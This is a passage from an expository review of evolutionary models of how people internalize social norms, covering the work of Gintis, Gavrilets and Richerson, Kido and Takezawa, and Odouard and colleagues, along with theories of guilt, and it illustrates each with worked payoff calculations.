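Suppose that one woman carries a single copy of the allele and has learned the useful norm, while her partner has neither. Half of their children inherit the allele, and half of those learn the norm from her, so a quarter of the children have both. To replace herself, she needs one child with both, which takes four children on average, twice the ordinary family of two. For the combination to spread, she must have more than that, so (1 + t)(1 − u) must be greater than 2. If u is 0.05, the useful norm has to raise fitness by more than 110 percent. With t at 0.3, the product is only 1.235. Social pressure cannot help her descendants, because no neighbours have the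 norm to teach them.

Gintis lists four possible solutions. The norm could be extraordinarily useful. The allele could have some other benefit that outweighs its cost, making u negative. Children could be more likely to take after the parent who has the norm than the one who does not. Internalizers could tend to have children with each other, which keeps the allele and the norm together. He thinks some combination of these is plausible but offers no evidence about which actually happened.

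His simulation starts with 26 percent of the population already carrying the allele. It has 256 groups of 100 people arranged on a grid, with t = 0.3 and u = 0.05. In each group, ten people begin with both norms, ten have only the useful norm, 74 lack the allele, and the other six are one of each remaining type. Gintis gave each group its own random values for teaching (γ from 0 to 0.60), copying (α from 0 to 0.5) and the cost of the altruistic norm (s from 0.01 to 0.10). He also gave each group a norm that is costly to the person who follows it and can either help or harm everyone else.

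In each round, about 5 percent of each group moved to a neighboring group. These migrants kept their genes and the useful norm but dropped the altruistic one, an assumption Gintis chose because it makes altruism harder to sustain. When a group shrank below a minimum size, usually zero or ten people, a copy of another randomly chosen group replaced it.

Altruists rose from 10 percent of the population to more than 85 percent, and the system always settled within 100 rounds. Groups without internalizers soon vanished, except when more than 20 percent of people moved each round and dropped their altruism when they moved. No group with a harmful norm survived. The groups that lasted taught their members more intensively (average γ rose from 0.30 to at least 0.45), and their members seldom copied successful neighbours (average α fell from 0.25 to 0.09).

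These results depend on competition between groups more than Gintis's conclusion suggests. His claim that the model can do without it holds only for the stability of altruism within a single group. The condition that γ must exceed s would protect a harmful norm as well as a helpful one, and Gintis explains why most costly norms are helpful by arguing that groups with helpful norms do better. In the simulation, they did better by a wide margin. A norm with an effect of 0.9, followed by 85 percent of a group, adds about 0.77 to everyone's fitness, while following it reduces a person's own fitness by at most 10 percent. If the benefits had been closer in size to the losses, growth would have favoured altruistic groups much less.

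### Why people do not reject only the costly norms

Gintis expects biologists to ask why no mutation produced a rival to his altruist, someone who learns to wash and work hard but not to share. He replies that norms are cultural, so altruistic ones have no fixed feature that a gene could detect. If some did have such a feature, they would die out and altruistic norms without it would replace them. He adds that a capacity to sort norms would be complex, so it would have to evolve through a long series of mutations, each beneficial on its own.

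Gintis's payoffs give a rough estimate of how accurately a learner would have to sort norms to benefit from being selective. Suppose that a selective learner always rejects the altruistic norm but sometimes mistakenly rejects the useful one, and that sorting has no fitness cost. With t at 0.3 and s at 0.05, this learner does better than one who accepts every norm only if the error rate is below about 22 percent. If s is 0.10, the threshold rises to about 43 percent. A norm with a small cost can therefore spread unnoticed much more easily than one with a large cost.

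Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, explain cooperation as a by-product of people's habit of copying the majority. This habit is useful when people are deciding what to eat or whom to marry, because finding out for oneself takes effort. It can also keep people cooperating when doing so leaves them worse off. But people in the model also copy the successful, who are often those who do not cooperate. Conformity could sustain cooperation by itself only if it had more than half the weight in people's learning, and with that much conformity no new practice could spread.

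A much weaker tendency to conform is enough if people also punish each other. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers rarely have anything to do, so someone who refuses to punish gains very little, and a slight pull towards the majority outweighs that gain. For example, if people slip up 2 percent of the time and punishers lose half as much as the people they punish, conformity needs a weight of only about 0.01 to sustain punishment. People have even fewer occasions to punish someone for failing to punish, and in groups of 20 conformity needs a weight of about 0.004 to sustain that practice. Selection can then favour genes that make people less likely to slip up, because slips bring punishment. Cooperation here depends mostly on sanctions, and nobody has to value it for its own sake.

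Gintis similarly argues that people could internalize a norm of punishing shirkers even where they could not internalize one of cooperating, because punishing can cost each person much less. Suppose cooperating costs 0.40, too much for a γ of 0.3 to sustain. If 85 percent of people punish shirkers and only 2 percent shirk, each punisher bears a cost of less than 0.01.

Like Gintis, Henrich and Boyd must assume that people are bad at recognizing when a norm works against them. Henrich argues that anyone who knew enough to spot such a case would also know enough to choose the best action without copying others. He cites an experiment by Smith and Bell in which people imitated others just as strongly when their own interests conflicted with the group's as when the two coincided. In another comment on Henrich's article, the economist Alex Possajennikov finds it less convincing that people have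 trouble telling these situations apart.

Many altruistic acts do require an obvious sacrifice. The hungry forager knows she is giving up food when she carries the honey home, and a soldier who stays at his post knows he may die. People would not need a gene for recognizing altruistic norms if they could already recognize them through hunger and fear.

But many useful norms are unpleasant too. Gintis's own examples include self-control, work habits and planning for the future, which all take effort now and bring benefits later. A child who rejected every unpleasant rule would miss most of what makes learning valuable. People can easily see what a norm demands of them now, but not how it will affect the number of children they have. This argument explains sharing food better than it explains dying in battle, because a dead soldier cannot benefit later. Gintis accepts that socialization has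 limits. He observes that no society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute what they can and take only what they need, and he suggests that defectors gain too much from breaking it.

### Why internalizers might beat strategic imitators

Gintis also considers why anyone would be better off valuing a norm than following it only when it pays. He answers that people pursue what they want rather than trying to maximize their fitness. Natural selection shaped those wants so that pursuing them usually led to more offspring in the past. When culture began to change faster than genes could adapt, what people wanted drifted away from what was good for them. Internalization solved this by giving humans a programmable objective function, the economists' term for whatever an agent tries to maximize. Parents and neighbours could then instil goals that selection had not had time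 to build in. AI developers attempt roughly the same thing through training. People without the allele could imitate a clean and hard-working neighbour, but they do not want to. Copying successful people would not correct this, because they judge success by what they already want.

This is a good explanation of why people internalize useful norms. A child who does not mind being dirty, and does not know that washing prevents disease, will not wash for strategic reasons. The explanation is weaker for the forager who brings home the honey. She already wants the honey and her neighbours' goodwill, and she can see whether anyone is around, so she needs no new goals to share in company and eat alone. Gintis's model does not compare internalizers with someone who values hygiene and hard work but shares honey only when others are around, because people without the allele can never acquire the useful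 norm, and people with it are just as open to the costly one.

Gintis's best answer to her may be a remark near the end of the paper that some altruistic norms closely resemble behaviour that usually benefits the person doing it. Telling the truth is generally beneficial, so people can easily come to treat it as a matter of right and wrong. It is also prudent to have a reputation for punishing those who hurt us, and Gintis thinks people can easily move from that to punishing on principle. Sharing honey could work the same way. It brings goodwill in camp, so the rule usually benefits those who follow it, and puts them at a disadvantage only on the few occasions when nobody would find out if they broke it. A learner cannot easily reject the rule for those occasions alone, because the same rule covers both cases.

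But then reputation matters after all, because it makes the rule useful. The forager could also keep the benefits by using one simple cue, whether anybody is watching, to decide when to follow the rule.

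## Gavrilets and Richerson's model: punishing free riders

In Gintis's model, shunning teaches people a norm but takes nothing from them. Punishment that hurts can keep people to a rule even if they have never come to value it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out how in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They imagined people who follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If such people are common and their punishments are severe enough, nobody can gain by breaking the rule or by failing to punish someone who does.

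The argument applies equally to useless rules. Suppose a camp expects its members to pour away any honey they find. The honey is worth one unit to the forager who finds it, but her neighbours would take two units from her if she ate it. She and everyone else therefore pour their honey away, although the camp would be better fed without the rule. Punishment can explain why people follow a norm, but not why the norm requires sharing rather than waste.

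It is also unclear why anyone would start punishing. According to Henrich and Boyd, the 1992 work implies that punishers can multiply at first if they gain more from punishing than they lose by it, but only up to a modest frequency. People who cooperate and leave the punishing to others get the same benefits without the losses. Punishing these people as well would solve the problem, but only once enough people are willing to do it. Nobody in this account has to care about the rule, because people who would cheat if there were no punishers would still follow it as long as punishers were around.

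Sergey Gavrilets, a mathematical biologist, later joined Richerson to ask whether people in such groups would evolve to value norms for their own sake. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (2017), they simulated groups whose members could contribute to joint projects and punish free riders. At the start, the members cared almost entirely about material payoff.

### Adding a norm to the utility function

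Economists represent what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that gives each available action a score. A norm-utility model includes the norm in the score. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, trace the approach to the economist George Akerlof, whose function has three parts:

u = A₀π − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

Here π is the material payoff, and x is 1 if the person keeps the norm and 0 if she breaks it. Similarly, y is 1 if she believes in the norm and 0 if she doesn't, and ȳ is the share of other people who believe in it. The second term is the discomfort of acting against her own beliefs, and the third is the damage to her reputation. The A's set how much each term matters.

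Suppose that breaking the norm brings one extra unit of material payoff, that A₀ is 1, A₁ is 0.6 and A₂ is 1.2, and that 90 percent of people believe in the norm. Breaking it then reduces a person's utility by 1.08 through lost reputation, so even a disbeliever complies. If people could break the norm in secret, the third term would disappear, and even a believer would break it, because 0.6 of discomfort is less than the one unit she gains. Akerlof used the function to explain why norms that make people worse off can last. It also shows that a person can sincerely believe in a norm and still need her neighbours' disapproval to make her follow it.

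Gavrilets and Richerson's function has no term for reputation:

u = (1 − η)π + η(ax + by)

In this formula, x is 1 if the person contributes to the group's project, and y is 1 if she punishes free riders. The group's culture attaches a value a to contributing and b to punishing. Her capacity to internalize norms is a single number, η (eta), which runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight she puts on those values. She inherits η and keeps it for life, but mutation can change it slightly between parent and child, so selection can raise or lower it over generations.

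Following a norm is worth it to an individual when the normative part of her utility outweighs the material loss. Contributing is therefore worth it when the loss is smaller than aη/(1 − η).

| Weight on norms (η) | Largest loss accepted if a = 0.5 | Largest loss accepted if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
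| 1 | any | any |

Most of these people would give up something to follow a norm, but only someone with an η of 1 would follow it no matter how much they had to give up.

Each agent assumes that everyone else will repeat their action from the previous round, and chooses the action that gives it the highest utility. Agents do not plan ahead, so none of them punishes to scare others into contributing later. Punishing brings only a loss in the current round, so an agent with an η of 0 never has a reason to do it.

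### Joint work against nature and against other groups

Gavrilets and Richerson considered two kinds of joint project. In one, a group works against nature, for example by hunting large animals or driving off predators, and the group's success depends on its own effort. In the other, groups compete with each other, perhaps over territory, so the same effort achieves less when rivals work harder.

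Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, reused parts of the 2017 model and gave a simple payoff of the second kind. Each member of a group receives the group's total effort divided by the average effort of all groups, and contributors give up one unit. In a group of eight with four contributors, when the average group also has four, everyone receives one unit. If a fifth person contributes, everyone receives 1.25, so the group receives two more units in total. But the new contributor gets back only a quarter of the unit she gave up, which leaves her 0.75 worse off. With a at 1, she would need an η above 0.43 to contribute unprompted.

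In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) reran essentially the 2017 model before adding to it. They used 500 groups of 16 agents, who all started with an η between 0 and 0.05. In each generation the groups went through 40 rounds of joint work, and in every round each agent had a one in four chance of reconsidering what to do.

Selection then acted first on groups, which left copies of themselves in proportion to the number of contributions their members had made, and then on individuals within the resulting groups, who reproduced according to their average material payoff. Finally, half of each group moved to other groups. Kido and Takezawa varied both a and b from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 121 combinations, compared with nine in the 2017 paper. They ran each combination 25 times, for 30,000 generations per run.

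### Why valuing punishment works better than valuing contribution

Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved far more easily and changed behaviour much more when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting contribution alone was not effective. The rerun showed the same pattern. When the norm placed enough value on punishing relative to contributing, more than 80 percent of agents contributed, 30 to 50 percent punished, and average η settled between 0.2 and 0.4.

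The payoffs above help to explain this. If two people in a group of eight contribute on principle and the other six are selfish, the group gets two contributions. Suppose the two principled people punish instead, each taking 0.4 units from every free rider. A selfish member then saves 0.75 units by not contributing but loses 0.8, so all six start to contribute. The group now has at least three times as many contributions and leaves about three times as many copies of itself.

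Punishers also fall less far behind the other members of their own group. Someone who contributes among free riders ends every round one unit below them. Once punishment has made everyone contribute, a punisher is behind only by what she loses by punishing, which is little when offenders are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, contrast this with contributing, which lowers a person's payoff by just as much in a group full of contributors.

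Using a finer scale, Kido and Takezawa found that a group can value contribution too highly, which the earlier work had missed. When a and b were both 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably. When they raised a to 1 and kept b at 0.5, only about 3 percent of agents contributed. They suggest that free riders exploit people who have internalized a norm of cooperation.

A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose contributing and punishing each bring a net loss of 0.5 units. If a and b are both 0.5, a person needs an η above 0.5 to do either, so anyone who contributes will also defend herself by punishing free riders. If a is 1 and b is still 0.5, she starts contributing at an η of 0.33 but does not punish until 0.5. People between those two values support free riders without punishing them. A lineage whose η rises gradually from near zero has to pass through that range, where selection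 within the group pushes η back down.

The timing in one of the successful runs fits this account. The average η rose slowly over the first 1,200 generations, while hardly anyone cooperated. Then, within about 100 generations, some groups filled with contributors while others did not, and the cooperative groups took over. The groups behaved differently but stayed genetically similar throughout, as expected when half of every group leaves each generation. If more than half of a group punished, nearly everyone in it contributed, so a small chance difference in the number of principled people a group received could determine the whole group's behaviour.

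### People immune to norms and people who would sacrifice anything

Intermediate values of η were the most common result in the 2017 simulations, but some populations contained a small number of "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for their group regardless of the material loss, and "undersocialized" people, whom norms did not influence. These two types correspond to the bottom and top rows, respectively, of the table of accepted losses. NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute that announced the paper, presented this as a prediction that people differ genetically in their ability to internalize norms. In the same announcement, Gavrilets said that such models could help explain why institutions often fail when one country borrows them from another.

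The cooperative populations in Kido and Takezawa's rerun were similarly split between vigilantes, who had strongly internalized the norm of punishing, and conditional cheaters. An average η of 0.3 could equally come from a minority with a high η and a majority with an η near zero, so it does not show that a typical member had moderately internalized the norm.

If sanctions ended, a vigilante would carry on, but selfish members would contribute only until they next reconsidered. Each has a one in four chance of reconsidering each round, so about 90 percent would have done so within eight rounds of the last vigilante leaving. Punishing free riders is the only thing people in these simulations do purely because they value it, since nobody penalizes them for failing to punish.

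Agents in the model come to value mainly the duty to punish, but the same inherited weight, η, also applies to the norm of sharing, so the model can still apply to the forager alone with her honey. A vigilante with an η of 0.6, in a group where a is 0.5, would accept a loss of up to 0.75 units to contribute even if nobody could punish her. Selection for principled punishers can therefore produce some principled sharers, much as costly norms spread alongside useful ones in Gintis's model. This depends on Gavrilets and Richerson's assumption that a single inherited weight governs every norm. If people could inherit a taste for punishing others separately from a taste for sharing, selection might favour hypocrites who scold others for eating honey but eat it themselves when alone.

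Differences in rank also affect how many people internalize a norm. In a model by Lozano and colleagues, group members fought over the proceeds of their joint work. The higher-ranked fighter won nine times out of ten, took the loser's share and rose further. The norm covered only contributing, and nobody punished free riders. When rank had no upper or lower limit, the top half of society stopped contributing and lived off the bottom half. Few people internalized the norm, and those who did were mostly of low rank and almost never reproduced. When Lozano and colleagues limited the differences in rank, people changed rank more often, internalization reached a significant level, and a large part of the population cooperated.

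That result is an exception to the finding that promoting contribution alone is ineffective, but it may depend on an unusual assumption. In this version, people discount material payoffs that they expect stronger members to take from them. Someone of middling rank counts each unit at half its value, and someone four steps lower counts it at about an eighth. The material loss from contributing therefore matters little to people at the bottom, who need very little internalization to contribute. The hierarchical result also poses a problem for the evolutionary account if, as some researchers now suspect, many Pleistocene groups were less equal than is usually assumed.

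### Adding conformity

In all of these models, the modellers decide what the norm favours. The numbers a and b are the same in every group and never change, so agents can evolve to care about the norm but have no part in making it. A critic could fairly say that the simulations show how people come to internalize an existing norm of punishing free riders, but don't explain where that norm comes from.

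Kido and Takezawa added a second kind of norm, which the agents produce themselves. Psychologists call norms of this kind descriptive, because they are about what people usually do, whereas injunctive norms are about what people ought to do. Each agent inherited a second weight, for conformity. The higher it was, the more the agent favored doing whatever most of its group had done in the previous round, even if that was free riding.

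When the conformity weight started near zero, it stayed there, and the results barely changed. In a group of free riders, a conformist free rides too. But Kido and Takezawa think people were already conformists, as even young children and some birds are, before they faced problems of large-scale cooperation. Conformity would then have been an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose and came to serve another, as feathers first kept birds warm and later helped them fly. So they started the average conformity weight at 0.3 in a further set of runs.

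Cooperation then evolved under many more norms. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, more than 70 percent contributed, compared with only 3 percent before. Even with a and b both at zero, when no moral rule favoured contributing or punishing, about 60 percent contributed. The populations ended up in one of two states.

| | Sustained by punishment | Sustained by conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Average conformity weight | 0.14 | 0.43 |
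| Members who punish | 48% | 10% |
| Where it is common | Under most of the norms tested | Where the norm puts little value on punishing, or none on contributing |
| Level of cooperation | Higher | Intermediate, with large differences between groups |

Conformity often came first, and punishment later replaced it. In one run with a at 1 and b at 0.5, conformity had produced a cooperative population with few punishers by generation 300. Cooperation then fell to about half between generations 1,000 and 2,000, while groups of punishers began to form. By generation 2,500, nearly everyone both contributed and punished, and the conformity weight had almost disappeared. The share of punishers later dropped by about half, presumably because there was little left to punish. Kido and Takezawa describe conformity as scaffolding because it creates enough cooperative groups, and large enough differences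 between groups, for the willingness to punish to become established.

This only partly answers the objection. The runs with a and b at zero show cooperation without outside moral pressure, but they need a population that is already conformist, which the modellers also assume. The injunctive norm is still fixed, as it was in the 2017 model. Kido and Takezawa acknowledge this and suggest that future models should let groups with different moral rules compete, citing the Reformation as a case where such rules clashed. Neither model can deal with Boyd and Richerson's useless rules, because the norms in both reward only two things, contributing and punishing free riders. In Gintis's simulation, by contrast, groups had different norms, some of them harmful, so competition could remove the harmful ones.

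The conformity result also depends on how children learn. Kido and Takezawa's agents start with randomly chosen behaviour. If they start with their parents' behaviour instead, conformity makes free riding so stable that cooperation cannot begin.

### What sanction does and what competition between groups does

Sanctions explain why the selfish members of these populations contribute. They have to be nearly constant because such members respond only to what the group did last round. In these simulations the sanctions are constant, since a punisher detects and penalizes every free rider in the group, an assumption that other modellers have since relaxed. Gossip and memory play no part, so nobody treats an agent who moves to a new group differently for what it did in the old one. Cooperation here needs punishers in the present but no lasting reputation, unlike in Akerlof's function or Alexander's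 theory.

Competition between groups explains why anybody is willing to punish. Kido and Takezawa note that selection among individuals always works against internalization in their model, because an agent that pursues its own payoff does better than a principled member of the same group. Internalization can increase only because groups with more contributors leave more copies of themselves. This also applies to groups that work only against nature, if a more productive group can replace a less productive one without fighting it. The conformity-based societies need the same competition, although they need very little punishment.

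Both halves of the explanation are historically questionable. Kido and Takezawa's groups exchange half their members every generation, which is more than real hunter-gatherers do. This is a conservative assumption, since it makes cooperation harder to evolve. The assumption about punishment is less conservative. Ju/'hoansi camps seldom even scolded people for low effort, so a norm that values punishing free riders above contributing looks more like an assumption that makes the model work than a description of such a camp.

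## Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman's model: cooperation when half of all acts go unseen

In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, punishers catch every free rider. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2023) let half of all acts go unseen. They wanted to know whether internalization could keep agents cooperating when they can't be punished, and whether it would spread if it started out rare.

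In each round, an agent can give up an amount c to produce a larger benefit b for its group. Before acting, each agent learns the chance, p, that somebody will see what it does. Each p is drawn anew every round and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all acts go unseen. The group then divides the benefits equally among its members, leaving out anyone it saw defecting.

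When the group catches an agent, that agent loses only its share for that round. It can collect a share again in the next round, and nobody treats it differently. Odouard and colleagues call this an imperfect form of indirect reciprocity, but no agent has a reputation that outlasts the round.

An agent cooperates when

p × B ≥ (1 − π)c

Here B is the share that each recipient got in the previous round, and π (pi) is the agent's propensity to cooperate. An agent with a π of 0 is a conditional cheater, which weighs the share it can expect to lose against the cost of cooperating. Suppose b is three times c and everyone cooperated in the last round, so B is also three times c. The conditional cheater then cooperates only if p is at least 1/3. With a π of 0.5 the threshold drops to 1/6, and with a π of 1 it is zero, so the agent cooperates even when it is certain nobody will see. All agents mistakenly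 do the opposite of what the rule prescribes 5 percent of the time.

An internalizer's π moves towards 1 when most of the group cooperates and towards 0 when most of the group defects. Selfish learners move their π in whichever direction has recently brought them higher payoffs, and static agents never change theirs. In this model, internalizing a norm therefore means following the majority even at a loss, which is narrower than valuing the norm for its own sake.

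### How a few committed members keep others cooperating

Because B depends on how many agents cooperated, each defection leaves other potential defectors with less to lose. If a large group of conditional cheaters started with full cooperation, with b still three times c, everyone with a p below 1/3 would defect in the next round. That would reduce the share to about 2.1 times c and raise the threshold to 0.47, so more agents would defect in the round after. The table compares this group with one in which a fifth of the members have a π of 1, leaving out mistakes, births and deaths.

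| Round | Cooperation if all are conditional cheaters | Cooperation if one in five always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 2 | 53% | 65% |
| 3 | 44% | 62% |
| 4 | 36% | 61% |
| 5 | 26% | 60% |
| 6 | 8% | 60% |
| 7 | 0% | 60% |

In the second group, committed members supply only 20 of the 60 percentage points of cooperation. The other 40 come from conditional cheaters, who cooperate half the time because the share they could lose is still worth keeping. If fewer than one in ten members were committed, cooperation would collapse as it does in the first group. By the same arithmetic, conditional cheaters can sustain cooperation without committed members when b is more than about 3.4 times c.

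### Two simulated worlds

Small changes to a simulation like this can greatly alter its results, so Odouard and colleagues built two versions. The abstract version has 60 groups of 35 agents. Groups meet in pairs and sometimes fight, about once every four agent lifetimes. The group with the higher average fitness is more likely to win, and a copy of it replaces the loser. In the naturalistic version, ten groups of 20 start on a grid of 100 squares. Agents forage on their own square or a neighbouring one, and crowding reduces what they find. Groups never fight, but successful ones grow and found new groups on nearby land. For most of the analysis, Odouard and colleagues set migration so that an agent had about a 50 percent chance of dying outside the group it was born into.

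Internalizers made up 2 percent of the starting population, with the rest split evenly between selfish learners and static agents. In the comparison runs, unconditional cooperators replaced the internalizers. Both conditions therefore began with a few agents that group competition could favour, and any difference in results came from how internalizers' behaviour differs from that of unconditional cooperators.

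Internalizers never became a majority. Cooperation failed when b was low compared with c and flourished when b was high, whether or not internalizers were present. They made a difference at intermediate ratios of b to c, about 3 to 3.5 in the naturalistic simulation and 3.25 to 3.5 in the abstract one. Because the 5 percent error rate produces a little cooperation by accident, Odouard and colleagues counted only cooperation above that level. At most of these intermediate ratios, the presence of internalizers at least doubled the cooperation they counted. The effect was largest when internalizers averaged about 10 percent of the population.

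Most of the increase came from other agents, as in the table. In the naturalistic simulation with a ratio of 3, internalizers raised overall cooperation even though they cooperated less than the other agents.

### Polarizing, catalyzing and stabilizing

Cooperation rose and fell in cycles, and internalizers affected the cycles by polarizing groups. Groups with many internalizers tended to have either very high or very low cooperation, because an internalizer exaggerates whatever its neighbours are already doing. Their average cooperation was no higher than that of other groups, but they differed more from one another, which gave competition between groups more variation to act on.

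The values from the abstract simulation, where c and baseline fitness are both 1, show how this can help. The second group in the table settles at an average fitness of 2.2, while a group without any cooperation averages 1. If the two fight, the cooperative group wins about 69 percent of the time. "All you need is one group that has a lot of cooperators", Odouard says in *New study helps explain why people cooperate when no one is looking* (2023), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute.

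Internalizers also helped start recoveries in cooperation, especially after long, deep slumps. In the explanation Odouard and colleagues propose, internalizers calculate like everyone else when almost everyone defects, so they lose nothing by being internalizers and their numbers can drift upwards. Eventually a group with many of them happens to cooperate more than usual. If cooperation passes one half, the internalizers become committed to it, other members follow because they have more to lose, and the group starts to spread.

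Populations with internalizers were much less likely to get stuck in very long slumps, although their average slump was slightly longer. At a randomly chosen moment in a slump, the chance that the slump lasted more than 3,000 rounds in total was 33 percent without internalizers and 3 percent with them. The reduction in very long slumps appeared only in the naturalistic simulation. Odouard and colleagues suspect that geography keeps neighbouring groups different long enough for a cooperative one to emerge, whereas in the abstract simulation migrants mix evenly across all groups.

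Internalizers strongly stabilized cooperation in both simulations. In the abstract one, groups in which most members cooperated stayed that way 96 percent of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalizers, and 76 percent of the time if fewer were. If those rates held for five periods, about 82 percent of the groups with more internalizers would still be cooperative, compared with 25 percent of the groups with fewer.

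### Why the gaps did not make internalizers common

Where outer sanctions often fail, internalization is useful to the group but puts the individual at the greatest disadvantage. In the settled group from the table, a conditional cheater defects in the half of all rounds where it is least likely to be seen and averages a fitness of 2.25, compared with 2 for a committed member. If every act were certain to be seen, both would cooperate every time and have the same fitness.

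This difference causes the cycle. When cooperation is high, internalizers keep cooperating even when others safely cheat, so they leave fewer offspring and become rarer. Cooperation then weakens, the remaining internalizers go back to calculating whether to cooperate, and their disadvantage disappears. Gavrilets and Richerson's populations had no such cycle because their agents' norms did not depend on what the majority did.

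Odouard and colleagues stress that internalizers were free to die out. But they could not disappear for long, because 1 percent of newborns take one of the three learning styles at random, which makes about one newborn in 300 an internalizer whatever its parent was. With the three styles equally likely, chance alone would keep internalizers at around a third of the population in the long run. They reached about a third only where they hardly ever cooperated, as in the abstract simulation at a ratio of 3. Where they did the most good, they made up only a tenth of the population. Selection therefore seems on balance to have worked against them, and the simulations show how a disfavoured minority can persist and still change how everyone else behaves.

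Kido and Takezawa's finding that conformity stayed near zero unless the population already had it seems to conflict with this result. The reason may be that their agents had to evolve conformity gradually from almost nothing, while Odouard and colleagues' simulations kept supplying fully formed internalizers. Odouard and colleagues suggest that people may already have had mechanisms for copying useful behaviour, from which internalizers could have arisen.

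### Commitment that depends on the majority

An internalizer of this kind loses its commitment among defectors. In the abstract simulation, π moves half the remaining distance to its target each round. After three rounds in a mostly defecting group, an internalizer that began with a π of 1 has a π of 0.125 and behaves almost like a conditional cheater. In the naturalistic simulation, π moves only a twentieth of the remaining distance each round, so the agent takes 14 rounds to lose half its commitment. The forager would keep bringing honey home unseen as long as most of her camp shared, and would start eating it alone some time after they stopped.

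The unconditional cooperators in the comparison runs are closer to people who value a norm for its own sake, and they did less to support cooperation. They keep contributing in groups where nobody else does, which puts them at a disadvantage when their numbers need to recover. The results therefore support a conscience that lets people stop cooperating when most others have stopped, rather than one that keeps them cooperating alone.

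Kido and Takezawa took cooperative groups out of their evolving population and had them play another 40 rounds. Cooperation based on conformity to the majority was unstable, because a chance fall in the number of cooperators also weakened the norm. Odouard and colleagues' groups have some protection from this, since conditional cheaters who fear losing their share help maintain the cooperative majority.

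### What a lasting reputation would change

The gaps in observation matter so much here partly because the group forgets every offence after one round. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, analysed a population in which a good or bad reputation lasts until somebody next sees the person act. People help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. In this population, missed observations make no difference to whether cooperation is stable. Suppose someone with a bad reputation loses 3 units of help per round. If people see every act, someone who wrongly refuses to help loses 3 units. If they see only half, the chance of a bad reputation is halved, but the reputation lasts twice as long, so the person has a 50 percent chance of losing 6.

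Kim and Murase note that this works only if people live long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them, and if everyone agrees on who has a bad reputation. Cooperation is harder to sustain when reputations are sometimes unavailable. If help benefits the recipient three times as much as it burdens the giver, people must be able to learn a recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. That condition could fail for an offender who moves to a camp where nobody has heard the gossip.

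Another difference is that Kim and Murase's agents cannot tell in advance which of their acts will go unseen, while Odouard and colleagues' agents know the chance of being seen each time. A lasting reputation makes up for unseen acts when agents cannot predict them. When agents know their chances, it can only reduce cheating, because a conditional cheater with more to lose still cheats when it is sure enough that nobody will see.

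### How far the result extends

Internalizers mattered only within a narrow range of benefits from cooperation, and nobody knows whether the benefits of ancestral cooperation fell within it. Odouard and colleagues argue that this is the important range, because cooperation there is possible but hard to maintain. Internalizers also had an effect only when there was both punishment and competition between groups, so the model shares the dependence on group selection that makes Gavrilets and Richerson's account contentious. It requires less of punishers, because withholding a share takes nothing from the group and the other members gain from it. But Odouard and colleagues built this sanction into the model and did not ask whether it would evolve.

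The even spread of p between 0 and 1 is also a modeling convenience. It makes safe opportunities to cheat common, since one act in ten has less than a 10 percent chance of being seen. If foragers had fewer such opportunities, commitment would have been less of a disadvantage, but it would also have prevented less cheating.

Finally, internalizers in the model respond to how many members actually cooperated, whether or not anyone saw them. A camp might infer this from the amount of food to share, but one missing honeycomb would be hard to notice. If people judge what most others do by what they can see, they will probably overestimate how well others behave when alone, and secret cheating would weaken their commitment less than it does in these simulations.

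## Guilt as an inner penalty and as a signal to others

In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, agents that stayed honest when unobserved earned less than groupmates who cheated when it was safe, and they depended on competition between groups to make up the difference. Theorists of guilt look instead for a benefit to the honest individual. They describe guilt as both an inner penalty, which makes people feel, when tempted, the social harm they would suffer later, and a signal that marks someone as a safe partner. In *The Evolution of Guilt*, O'Connor (2016) used evolutionary game theory, which models how more successful strategies spread, to argue that guilt can benefit an individual both before and after wrongdoing.

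### A penalty felt before the act

Suppose the honey is worth one unit to the forager today, and eating it alone gives her an even chance of losing three units of help next season. Her expected loss is 1.5 units, so on average she would end up half a unit worse off. But if next season counts only half as much to her as today, that loss feels like 0.75 units, and she eats the honey. Half a unit of anticipated guilt would be enough to stop her, and she would be better off because the guilt makes up for her impatience.

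Guilt can help the person who feels it because other people are likely to respond to what she does. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) describes two such responses, drawing on O'Connor's earlier paper. Partners who remember a selfish act may withhold favours, and groups may punish it. The paper also describes a case where guilt helps without either response. Two hunters have agreed to hunt a stag, and one is tempted to chase a hare. If a share of the stag is worth three units and the hare one, she does better to stay with the stag as long as her partner stays too. Guilt about leaving then keeps her to a choice that was already in her interest, whether or not anyone would have punished her for leaving.

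Punishment can also produce something like an inner penalty from scratch. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) simulated 100 agents that ate from a shared food supply. Each agent had a mood that rose or fell with events such as losing energy, and its mood changed how much it ate. Evolution set the direction and strength of these effects. When agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more in a bad mood, and their populations overused the supply and crashed. In other runs, agents could take energy from anyone who ate more than they tolerated. These agents evolved to eat less both in a bad mood and after seeing others punished, and some of their populations avoided the crash.

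This mood resembles guilt only loosely, because it responded to any loss of energy, so a hungry agent held back just as an offender did. Still, the simulation shows that selection under frequent punishment can produce a feeling that restrains behaviour, even in agents with no idea of right and wrong.

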